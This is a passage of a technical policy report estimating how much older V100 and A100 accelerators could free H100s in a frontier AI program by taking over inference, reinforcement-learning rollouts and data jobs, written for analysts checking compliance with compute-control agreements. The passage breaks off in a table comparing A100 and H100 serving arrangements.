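# Older AI accelerators in supporting roles: inference, reinforcement-learning rollouts and data processing

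## The jobs in building a frontier model and the chips that do them

AI accelerators are processors for the matrix arithmetic inside neural networks. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, run thousands of these chips in data centers. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, releases a new generation every two or three years, and the old chips mostly keep working. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as a mixed fleet in which older devices "remain productive" while newer ones arrive. A legacy accelerator is a data-center AI chip at least two generations old, chiefly Nvidia's V100 (2017) and A100 (2020). A modern accelerator is a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100 (2022) or newer.

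Several groups have proposed international agreements that would restrict frontier AI by controlling these chips. Such agreements would typically register accelerators and their locations, track new ones from the factory into monitored data centers, and set a compute threshold, an amount or speed of computation above which monitoring applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies of eight proposals and argues that monitoring can work at low thresholds, but that argument does not cover legacy chips without built-in security.

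A compliance analyst might find that a state bound by such an agreement holds several thousand V100s and A100s. The state is unlikely to pretrain a frontier model on them, but they would still help a hidden program if they could do work that would otherwise occupy H100s. The analyst has to estimate how much they would help, which depends on what that work is and which part of a chip it uses most heavily.

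### How a model learns and how it writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its abilities are stored in its weights, billions of numbers that the chips multiply with numbers representing the tokens to calculate a probability for each possible next token. In training, the chips process a batch of text, measure how far the predictions were from the actual next tokens, and compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. Changing the weights this way is called a gradient update. Pretraining repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

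The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes far more about this process than commercial developers do. Its Olmo 3 models have 7 and 32 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then another 35 days on 1,024. The total is roughly 40,700 chip-days, or 111 chip-years.

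Spreading the work over a thousand chips shortens training to weeks, but the chips must then stay synchronized. Each group of chips processes different text and computes its own gradient, and the cluster must combine all the gradients before the next step so that every group continues from identical weights. For 32 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, each gradient is 64 GB, and the chips repeat this exchange at every step for six weeks. Models too large for one chip add more traffic, because neighboring chips hold slices of the model and pass intermediate results back and forth during each step.

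Chips that pretrain a model together need fast, expensive networks. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Ai2's H100s sit eight to a server, with high-speed links between the servers. A slow chip in a synchronized cluster holds up all the others, so a program gains little by adding V100s to a run on H100s. A state could pretrain an older kind of model on A100s alone. Nvidia's H100 product page, for example, uses as its baseline an A100 cluster training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020. A program aiming for the frontier would use its A100s for other jobs.

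Running a model once its weights are fixed is called inference, and it has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once. It uses each weight it loads on many tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. In decode, the chip produces the output one token at a time. For each new token it must load the weights from memory again and does relatively little arithmetic with them, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can read from its own memory. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, also distinguishes a compute-bound phase from a memory-bound one.

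Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read 80 GB at 3.3 terabytes a second, which limits decode to about 42 tokens a second for a single text. The same calculation for an A100 with 80 GB gives 39 milliseconds and about 25 tokens a second. In practice a chip decodes many texts at once, and each pass over the weights yields one token for every text in the batch. This raises total output but slows each text.

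### Six jobs, and which of them need fast links

Building a frontier model involves, roughly in order, data filtering, synthetic data generation, pretraining, reinforcement learning and evaluation, with small experiments before and between these stages. The main run is the large, tightly connected training job that produces the new model's weights. A supporting job serves the main run without updating those weights.

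Data filtering turns raw text into training text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues cleaned a pool of some 9 trillion tokens, chose about 6 trillion for pretraining, and converted a large collection of academic PDFs into plain text. When a model scores or converts documents, each chip can process its own share without exchanging data with the others. Removing duplicates requires comparing documents across the whole collection, but that is more a job for ordinary processors and disks than for accelerators.

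Synthetic data is training text that a model writes, such as worked solutions, sample conversations and rephrased documents. Generating it is inference, and each prompt is independent of the others. Morrison and colleagues describe how Ai2 generated its synthetic data on AMD MI250X chips in the Frontier supercomputer. Ai2 also used Frontier to filter out reinforcement-learning prompts that the model already solved too often to learn from. All the training ran on H100s in Texas. The MI250X is neither a V100 nor an A100, so this case is little evidence of how fast those chips would be, but it shows that data generation and training can run on different hardware in different places.

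Pretraining needs linked chips because it updates the model's weights, and so do the shorter stages that follow it. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran two parallel "midtraining" runs on 512 H100s each, then a stage for long documents on 1,024. Fine-tuning on example answers also updates the weights, so it needs linked chips too, though fewer of them.

Reinforcement learning has two parts. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can score, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code that must pass tests, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favor what worked. One recorded and scored attempt is a rollout. The chips that update the weights are the trainer, and they exchange gradients as in pretraining. The chips that generate rollouts form the rollout pool. They need only prompts and periodic copies of the updated weights, and no data from one another. Morrison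 and colleagues call rollout generation "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". Their reasoning models produced rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens on average, up to a limit of 32,768, and the trainer's chips sat idle about three quarters of the time waiting for them.

Rollout chips communicate far less than pretraining chips, but they still need new weights as the model is updated. If the weights arrive late, the rollout pool produces attempts with an outdated version of the model. Li and colleagues treat this as the main constraint on how they schedule work across a mixed pool. They start from the premise that a large job may have to draw its rollout chips from several clusters because no single cluster has enough.

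Evaluation means running the model on test questions and scoring the answers. The model can answer each question independently, as when it generates synthetic data, and ordinary processors do most of the scoring for code and computer tasks.

Small experiments are harder to match to chips. A developer trains many small models, then discards them, to choose the recipe for the big one. These are real training runs in which chips must exchange gradients, but the smallest fit inside one server, where the chips already have fast links to each other. A fleet of old eight-chip servers could run many of these experiments. However, Ettinger and colleagues found that models trained at small scale can score no better than chance on some tasks, and that differences between models can be smaller than the benchmark's noise. They used pooled scores and substitute measures to address this, but some questions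 still need a test at larger scale, on linked chips.

Data filtering, synthetic data generation, rollouts and evaluation are the supporting jobs in the strict sense. In all of them, the chips can work in small, separate groups. A group is often a server rather than a single chip, because many models are too large for one chip's memory.

### Three generations of chip

A job on any chip is limited by the speed of arithmetic, the bandwidth for moving data, or the size of the memory, according to *All About Rooflines*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*. The table gives all three for the versions of the V100, A100 and H100 that Nvidia builds into its multi-chip servers. The V100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheet (2019), the A100 figures from Nvidia's datasheet (2021), and the H100 figures from Nvidia's product page, with one correction explained below. A TFLOPS is a trillion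 arithmetic operations a second.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 1,555 GB/s (40 GB version); 2,039 GB/s (80 GB version) | 3,350 GB/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 125 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS | about 989 TFLOPS |
| Formats in the matrix units | FP16 | FP64, TF32, BF16, FP16, INT8, INT4, binary | FP64, TF32, BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8 |

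The H100 has about 3.2 times the arithmetic throughput of the 80 GB A100 but only about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth. Decode depends heavily on bandwidth, and rollouts and synthetic data generation consist largely of decode, so an A100 should fall less far behind on those jobs than its age suggests. The V100 is further behind, by nearly 8 times in arithmetic and 3.7 times in bandwidth. An H100-equivalent is a chip's capacity as a multiple of one H100, and the figure for an old chip depends on the measure used. For example, 5,000 of the 80 GB A100s come to about 1,600 H100-equivalents by arithmetic and about 3,000 by bandwidth. An inventory that lists only "A100" is also ambiguous, because the 40 GB version has three quarters of the bandwidth and half the memory.

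Memory size matters most for the V100. The 32-billion-weight Olmo model takes 64 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on one large A100 with some space to spare, but it needs at least three of the larger V100s to leave any working space. A server with eight of the larger V100s has 256 GB in total, which holds at most 128 billion 16-bit weights, before counting the memory that decode needs for the text in progress.

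Nvidia's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOPS, but that rate applies only when the chip can skip zeros in a specially thinned-out model. The A100 datasheet gives rates both without and with zero-skipping, 312 and 624 TFLOPS. The H100 figure comparable to the A100's 312 is half of 1,979, or about 990. This is close to the preliminary 1,000 TFLOPS without zero-skipping that Nvidia (2022) gave when it introduced the chip, and to the 989 that Li and colleagues list for the H800, a variant with the same peak speed.

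Nvidia also gives larger multiples for the H100 over the A100. Its figure of about six times compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. Its "30X" figure for inference is a projection for a 530-billion-weight chatbot, and the H100 cluster in that comparison has a faster network than the A100 cluster. Neither figure is a sensible discount to apply to an older fleet for jobs that fit inside one server. Measured speeds are a better guide than any ratio of specifications. Older fleets also use more power and floor space for the same work, which the table leaves out.

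The last row concerns number formats, the ways of storing a number in bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of sizes with less precision. Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, ALCF (2021), list FP16 as the only format in the V100's matrix units, and Nvidia (2020) presents BF16 support as new with the A100. A developer who trains in BF16 would therefore have to convert the model before a V100 could run it at full speed. Eight-bit weights also help the V100 less than the newer chips. They still halve the memory the weights take up and the data read from it, compared with 16-bit weights, but the V100 performs only 62 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is slower than its own 16-bit rate. The A100 performs 624 trillion.

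### The claim to test

Freed compute is the number of modern accelerators released for the main run when older chips take over supporting jobs. For the analyst's V100s and A100s to produce any, three things have to be true:

1. The supporting jobs occupy a large part of the program's modern accelerators.
2. Legacy accelerators can do those jobs tolerably.
3. The modern accelerators released in this way can join the main run.

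*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports this finding for OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. But the rest of the spending includes experiments and models that the companies never released. Much of that is training, so the entire remainder can't be assumed to be work for old chips.

"Tolerably" in the second premise covers more than speed. Rollouts generated at half the speed are still useful. Rollouts from a stale model, or from a chip whose rounding gives slightly different probabilities, may be less useful for training, and a chip that cannot hold the model cannot do the job at any speed.

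The third premise, which people tend to skip, depends on where the modern chips are. Ai2 ran training and reinforcement learning on the same H100 cluster, so any H100s released from rollouts would already have had the links that pretraining needs. Its synthetic data was generated on Frontier, so moving that work to A100s would have released no H100s. A hidden program whose rollouts already run in a second building, on chips with low-bandwidth connections to the main cluster, could not enlarge its main run by moving them to older chips either. Old accelerators could still add rollouts, which would be useful if the trainer sits idle for most of the day.

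## How much of a developer's computing the supporting jobs take

Moving supporting jobs to older chips can free only the modern accelerators those jobs occupy. If a program spends 5% of its H100 time on rollouts, synthetic data, filtering and evaluation, it can free at most 5% of its H100s, however many A100s it owns. The movable share is the fraction of modern chip time that could in principle go to older chips. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so analysts have to estimate this share from partial figures of widely varying quality.

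A commercial developer also uses its chips to serve customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and reported a total of $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not break down the 66%. A hidden state program would have few or no customers, so nearly all its chips would do research and training, and the supporting jobs' share should be calculated from research compute.

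### Final training runs and everything else

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much of three companies' research compute spending went to final training runs, which produced the models the companies released. They needed each company's total research compute spending and the cost of its final runs.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI estimated it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. Those documents relied on projections for the last quarter of that year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, which brought the total to $5 billion.

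For most models, Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final run from the number of arithmetic operations in it:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI assumed that chips ran at 15–35% of their peak speed during pretraining, a fraction called utilization. It used the H800's peak of 989 TFLOPS and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For example, a run of 10^25 operations at 25% utilization and $2 an hour takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Epoch AI sampled the uncertain inputs from their ranges 50,000 times to get a range of estimates. Because companies pay for research months before a release, it matched each spending period to models released one quarter later. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it based its estimate on 40,000 to 100,000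 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which makes up about 40% of the estimated cost of the company's final runs. The estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could not subtract Hailuo's research costs from the total. The OpenAI figure would rise to 12% if research compute in 2024 cost $1 billion instead of $2 billion. Final runs remain a minority of the spending in both cases.

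The data are also getting old. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times what it spent in 2024, and it might divide a budget of that size differently.

Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not operations, and that chips probably sit idle more often during research than during a final run. Spending is the more useful measure for the analyst because an H100 sitting idle between experiments is still unavailable to the main run.

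### Why most of the remainder is training

Some supporting jobs are part of final training runs, and others are in the remaining 77% to 90% of research compute. Denain and Wu count post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, as part of the final run. The final-run shares of 9.6%, 22.6% and 12.3% therefore already include the rollouts for released models, so part of that compute could move to older accelerators.

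Much of the large share is not supporting work, because experiments and unreleased models are largely training. The remainder of OpenAI's computing also includes what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for the final run. Reinforcement-learning experiments are a partial exception, because they also generate rollouts. Denain and Wu also list synthetic data generation, which is inference.

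How the remainder divides among these is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI separates "training" compute from "research" compute, so it added the two together. The most specific split comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its forecasters predict that the leading company will spend 20% of its compute on generating synthetic data, 35% on research experiments, 20% on training runs and 5–10% on running AI systems that do research. If customers take another 20%, synthetic data comes to a quarter of research compute.

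One published case to compare with the forecast is phi-4, a Microsoft model. Generating its synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining it, according to a post that Epoch AI wrote with the Google DeepMind newsletter AI Policy Perspectives. The post describes phi-4 as "a relatively extreme example" because its developers relied heavily on text written by another model. The comparison also leaves out experiments, so synthetic data would be a smaller share of all the compute Microsoft used to develop phi-4.

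### The growth of reinforcement learning

Rollouts matter to the movable share only if developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, and until recently they didn't. According to the same Epoch AI post, pretraining took 90–99% of the compute for training a model when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Rollouts therefore could not have taken more than a few percent.

This changed with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The post estimates that OpenAI used less than 10% as much compute on reasoning training for o1-high, an early reasoning model, as it had used to pretrain GPT-4o, its presumed base model. For R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reinforcement learning took one fifth as much compute as pretraining. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to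 five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast cannot continue for long, since a developer that starts at 10% would match its pretraining compute after one more tenfold increase. The evidence for such trends is also limited, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning "thin".

Developers now differ widely in how much computing they use for post-training relative to pretraining. Patel and Kourabi (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that developers generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Seven months later, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put post-training at around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They thought OpenAI's share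 was much higher, because it had built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o and improved them for 18 months through post-training alone. These are analysts' estimates, and the companies have not confirmed them.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model, and that post-training compute now exceeded the compute used to pretrain that model. In May 2026 it released Composer 2.5, which starts from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model pretrained by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure includes continued pretraining, which needs linked chips, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is smaller. Cursor also announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger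 model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Pretraining that model may lower the share again.

Comparisons between pretraining and reinforcement learning often count arithmetic operations, but the analyst needs chip time. Reinforcement learning takes more chip time per operation because decode leaves a chip's arithmetic units waiting for memory. In their main text, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5–20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% during pretraining. Their appendix assumes 1–10% for reinforcement learning. If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have needed about 0.5 to 1.5 times as many chip-hours as its pretraining, despite using only a fifth as many operations. That would be 31–59% of the chip time for that model. The conversion is rough, since Denain and Wu chose these ranges to suit other companies'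 models, but it shows that a modest share of operations can take a large share of chip time.

### Rollouts against weight updates

In a synchronous system, each step of reinforcement learning, from generating rollouts to sending out the new weights, starts only after the previous one finishes. When the same chips run every step, rollouts' share of the time equals their share of chip-hours. Some systems give rollouts their own chips, and rollouts' share of chip-hours then depends on the number of chips in that pool.

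*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compares 80 methods of making rollouts more efficient and adds new measurements. Three papers on speeding up rollouts, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), *SortedRL* (2026) and *SRT* (2026), contain similar figures. The most detailed breakdown is in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes training reasoning models for Cantonese.

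| Source | Model and system | Rollouts' share |
|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, first stage | 8 billion weights; 30 billion weights | 37%; 23% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Synchronous training on production traces, first 60 steps; the same with longer reasoning | 49%; 58% |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, on four Nvidia A40s | at least 50% |
| *SRT* | Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, average of four algorithms | 65% |
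| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, second stage | 8 billion weights; 30 billion weights | 81%; 87% |

The Cantonese project, whose two models appear at both ends of the table, helps explain why the figures vary so much. In the first stage, the larger model spent more time updating weights (41%) than generating text (23%). In the second stage, the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, about 3,700 tokens per rollout for the larger one, and generation took 770 of the 889 seconds (87%) in a typical step. Gholipour and colleagues also found that generation's share of the time rose with the length of the answers. They cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for very long answers, over 90%. Ai2's trainer fits this pattern, as it mostly sat idle waiting for long rollouts.

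Most of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so the length of the answers is probably a better guide to a frontier program than any single row. Developers are moving toward longer tasks. Cursor, for example, mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. *SortedRL* identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on rollout speed, and this is also the measure on which the A100 comes closest to the H100.

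But part of this time is waste. In the Cantonese project, a few rollouts ran to the 16,384-token limit and took most of the clock time. In a synchronous system, chips that finish early sit idle until the longest rollouts are done. Better scheduling alone could recover some of those hours on modern chips, so a well-run program could move a smaller share of its computing to older chips than its raw timings suggest.

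### Low, middle and high estimates

These figures combine into a rough estimate of the movable share. Let *G* be the fraction of research chip time that goes to synthetic data, filtering and evaluation. Let *R* be the fraction of the remaining time that goes to reinforcement learning, and *S* the fraction of reinforcement-learning time that goes to rollouts. Then

movable share = *G* + (1 − *G*) × *R* × *S*

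| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G*: synthetic data, filtering and evaluation | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| *R*: reinforcement learning, as part of the rest | 5% | 33% | 60% |
| *S*: rollouts, as part of reinforcement learning | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Movable share | 4% | 31% | 63% |

The low column describes a developer like Qwen in Kourabi and Patel's estimate, with short rollouts and little synthetic data. In the middle column, *R* comes from the lower conversion of R1-Zero's operations into chip time, and *S* comes from the measurements with long answers. In the high column, *G* comes from the AI 2027 forecast, *R* comes from the higher conversion for R1-Zero, and *S* matches the second stage of the Cantonese project.

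Only *S* rests on direct measurement. *R* comes from estimates and company statements about a few models, and *G* is close to a guess, particularly the part for filtering and evaluation.

The formula also assumes that experiments and unreleased models use as much reinforcement learning as final runs do. This matters because they probably take most of the chip time. If final runs took 15% of research compute and the experiments contained no rollouts, the middle estimate would drop from 31% to 13%. The true figure is probably between the two, since developers run experiments on reinforcement learning as well as on pretraining. The Cantonese project, for instance, used 775 of its 2,472 chip-hours of reinforcement learning on failed attempts.

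Including small experiments that fit inside one old server could raise the share. The table leaves them out because they are training jobs, but moving them to A100s would still free H100s.

Supporting jobs can take a share of computing well above the middle estimate in a program that starts from downloaded weights, because someone else did the pretraining. Excluding failed attempts, the Cantonese project used 1,697 chip-hours for reinforcement learning and 327 for all its other training. If the second-stage timings hold for all of its reinforcement learning, roughly 70% of the project's chip time went to generating rollouts. However, such a program has no large pretraining run to speed up. The H100s it frees could go to weight updates, which would soon run short of rollouts, or to a new pretraining run.

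The share of computing that can move to older chips limits how many newer chips a program can free. A program with 10,000 H100s can free at most about 400 of them in the low case, 3,100 in the middle case and 6,300 in the high case. If all the freed chips went back to training, training could run at most 1 ÷ (1 − movable share) times as fast, or about 1.05, 1.4 and 2.7 times as fast in the three cases. Reaching these limits requires enough older chips to do all the supporting work at the pace the program needs. Beyond that point, another 10,000 A100s could produce more rollouts or synthetic data but would not free any more H100s.

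## How fast older accelerators run a finished model

Most of the supporting work is inference, and the simplest case to test is a finished model, whose weights no longer change. Two short calculations from a chip's specifications give the highest speed at which it could run such a model. Real speeds are lower, often by a wider margin on older chips.

### Two limits on speed

For each token in decode, a chip reads a record of the text so far as well as the weights. Engineers call this record the KV cache. It holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer of the model, and it saves the chip from processing the whole text again for each new token. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, estimate the limit for a single text by dividing the chip's bandwidth by the data it has to read:

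decode steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache)

A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Olmo 3, takes 64 GB in a 16-bit format. While a text is short, its KV cache is small enough to ignore. The 80 GB A100 reads 2,039 GB a second, so it can read all the weights about 32 times a second. The H100 reads 3,350 GB a second, so it can read them about 52 times a second.

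Prefill depends on arithmetic instead. For each input token, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, which gives

prefill tokens per second ≤ arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × number of weights)

The example model therefore needs 64 billion operations per input token. At peak speed, an A100 could process about 4,900 input tokens a second and an H100 about 15,500. Chips rarely sustain their peak, so it is fairer to assume half those rates, or about 2,400 for the A100 and 7,700 for the H100.

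This model is too large for a single V100 but fits on four of the 32 GB version, with 16 GB of weights on each chip. The four chips read their weights in parallel and together reach about 56 steps a second, roughly the speed of one H100. Each V100 therefore provides about 0.27 of an H100's decode speed, before counting the time the chips spend passing results to one another.

| 32 billion weights, 16-bit | V100 (32 GB) | A100 (40 GB) | A100 (80 GB) | H100 |
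|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode steps per second, per chip | 14 | 24 | 32 | 52 |
| Decode, as a share of an H100 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Prefill tokens per second at half of peak, per chip | 980 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 7,700 |
| Prefill, as a share of an H100 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |

### Long texts and small memories

Decoding many texts at once raises a chip's output until their KV caches fill its memory or the arithmetic takes longer than reading the data from memory.

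The size of the cache depends on the model's design. The example model could have 64 layers and store 1,024 numbers for each key and each value, which is a common shape for its size. At two bytes per number, each token would then take 2 × 64 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 MB, and a text of 8,000 tokens would take 2.1 GB. One 80 GB A100 has 16 GB left after loading the weights, enough for seven such texts, so an operator would probably spread the model over two chips.

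| Texts of 8,000 tokens | Four V100s | Two A100s (80 GB) | Two H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory left for KV caches | 64 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Texts that fit | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Shortest possible step | 35 ms | 39 ms | 24 ms |
| Tokens per second, per chip | 210 | 580 | 950 |

The A100 stays at 0.61 of an H100's speed because the two chips have the same amount of memory and so hold the same number of texts. The V100 drops to 0.22 because the model's weights fill half the memory of its group, leaving less room for texts.

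Short texts favor the H100. If the chips do arithmetic at half their peak speed, the pair of A100s spends as long on arithmetic as on reading memory once it holds about 190 texts, which fit if each has about 1,900 tokens. The pair of H100s reaches this point at about 370 texts of 1,000 tokens. For texts much shorter than 1,000 tokens, arithmetic limits both kinds of chip, and the A100 falls to about a third of the H100's speed even when generating text.

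How an A100 compares with an H100 on a whole job depends on the mix of reading and writing. At the speeds above, a 500-token question with a 10,000-token answer takes about 17.5 seconds on an A100 or 10.6 seconds on an H100, so the A100 runs at about 0.6 times the H100's speed. A 10,000-token document with a 100-token verdict takes 4.3 seconds or 1.4 seconds, a ratio of 0.33. An analyst who knows only that a program uses its A100s "for inference" would therefore be unsure of their value by a factor of almost two.

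An old fleet's output depends partly on how well its engineers sort requests by length, because reserving memory for long texts can waste much of it when the texts stay short. *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that simulates fleets of chips answering requests. In the simulation, an A100 that reserves room for 65,536 tokens per text handles 16 texts at once, while one that reserves 8,192 handles 128. For a record of real chat traffic in which 98.4% of requests stayed within 4,096 tokens, a separate pool for the short requests cut the simulated fleet from 14 A100s to 8.

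V100s do not have enough memory for very long texts. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says that long conversations with AI agents strain the chip's memory and force operators to move KV caches to the server's ordinary memory or disks. In the example model, a text of 262,000 tokens has a 69 GB cache. Two A100s could hold that cache along with the weights, but four V100s could not. Many newer models use designs that shrink the cache, so the length at which an old chip runs out of memory varies a lot.

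### Number formats, software and very large models

Eight-bit weights double the upper limit on decode speed, but the A100's matrix units lack FP8, the 8-bit format that the H100 added. If a developer supplies the example model in FP8, an H100 can read the weights about 105 times a second. An A100 operator who expands them to 16 bits stays at 32 steps a second, and the A100's speed relative to the H100 drops from 0.61 to 0.30. Converting the weights to INT8, which the A100 supports, restores the ratio to 0.61, but the conversion changes the rounding and needs testing.

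Software support for the V100 is also declining. In 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from version 13 of CUDA, its programming toolkit. Programs built with version 12 still run, but engineers have to adapt new models to the old software themselves. CUDA 13 still supports the A100, but that chip gets less attention than newer ones. SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmark started with seven kinds of chip, and the oldest from Nvidia was the H100. For a state program with competent engineers, these limits mean more work and slower performance, but they would hardly stop it.

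The largest models don't fit in one older server. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, has 671 billion weights. In an 8-bit format it takes 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight 80 GB A100s. An H100 server also has 640 GB, so it can't hold the model either. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has 141 GB according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so eight of them hold the model with more than 450 GB to spare.

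Two A100 servers can share the model if each takes half the layers. The first server passes a few thousand numbers per token to the second, and both stay busy by working on different batches at the same time. Each text takes a little longer, but total output falls by less. Three servers of the larger V100s would have 768 GB, leaving under 100 GB after the weights for all the texts in progress. A 4-bit format would shrink the weights to about 336 GB, which fits in a single A100 server, with some loss of accuracy.

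DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 37 billion, for any given token. It therefore needs far more memory than its amount of arithmetic would suggest. The A100 has as much memory as the H100, so the gap between them may be smaller on such a model than on a dense one, as long as the links between A100 servers are fast enough.

### V100s in a working system

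Few researchers have measured old and new chips side by side on language models. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024) did so in *GreenLLM* to cut carbon emissions, since using a chip for longer spreads the emissions from manufacturing it over more output. They compared a new chip, the 40 GB A100, with two older ones, the 16 GB V100 and the T4, a low-power Nvidia chip from 2018. They rented single-chip servers from Google Cloud, connected by a 16-gigabit network, and ran Llama models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program.

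They set latency targets for each kind of request. In a chat, for example, the first token had to appear within 200 milliseconds and each later one within 80. The V100 and T4 could meet these targets at many request rates with the smaller models but struggled with the largest. Prefill was harder for the old chips than decode, as the two limits predict: the V100 has 58% of that A100's memory bandwidth and 40% of its arithmetic speed. (The *GreenLLM* specifications list the V100 at 28 TFLOPS against Nvidia's 125, probably because they leave out the matrix units. An analyst who copied that figure would undervalue the chip fourfold.)

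Shi and colleagues tried two ways to divide the work. In one, the A100 did the prefill and sent the KV cache to an old chip, which did the decode. The transfer was the main bottleneck. With the largest model and a T4, the transfer needed more than 10 gigabits a second at only one prompt a second, and the system ran out of memory as requests increased. The model's weights take 14 GB, which leaves little room for caches on a 16 GB chip.

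The other way was speculative decoding, in which a small draft model on the old chip proposes several tokens and the large model on the A100 checks them all in one pass. This is faster than generating them one by one. If the draft model gave a token probability *p* and the large model gives it probability *q*, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, *q*/*p*). Together with a matching rule for replacing rejected tokens, this gives the output the same probabilities as if the large model had generated every token. Only the proposed tokens and their probabilities cross the network, so this needed 65 to 434 times less bandwidth than sending caches.

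A scheduler picked the lowest-emission arrangement that met the targets. It cut emissions per token by up to 31–41%, depending on the type of request, compared with an A100 working alone. The savings from old chips came at low request rates. When requests arrived faster, the scheduler ran both the draft model and the large model on the A100 alone. These results are encouraging evidence that V100s can do useful inference with ordinary software, but they come from models of 7 billion weights or fewer and from a fleet with capacity to spare, whereas a program meant to free H100s would keep every chip busy.

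### A simulation with the opposite answer

Chen and colleagues arrived at the reverse assignment, with old chips on prefill and new ones on decode. They simulated a Llama model with 70 billion weights receiving 100 requests a second, with lengths drawn from a record of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The first token had to arrive within 500 milliseconds and later tokens within 100. They priced an A100 at $19,400 a year and an H100 at $35,200.

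| Arrangement | Chips | Cost per year | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s, each doing both phases | 12 | $232,000 | 26 ms | not given |
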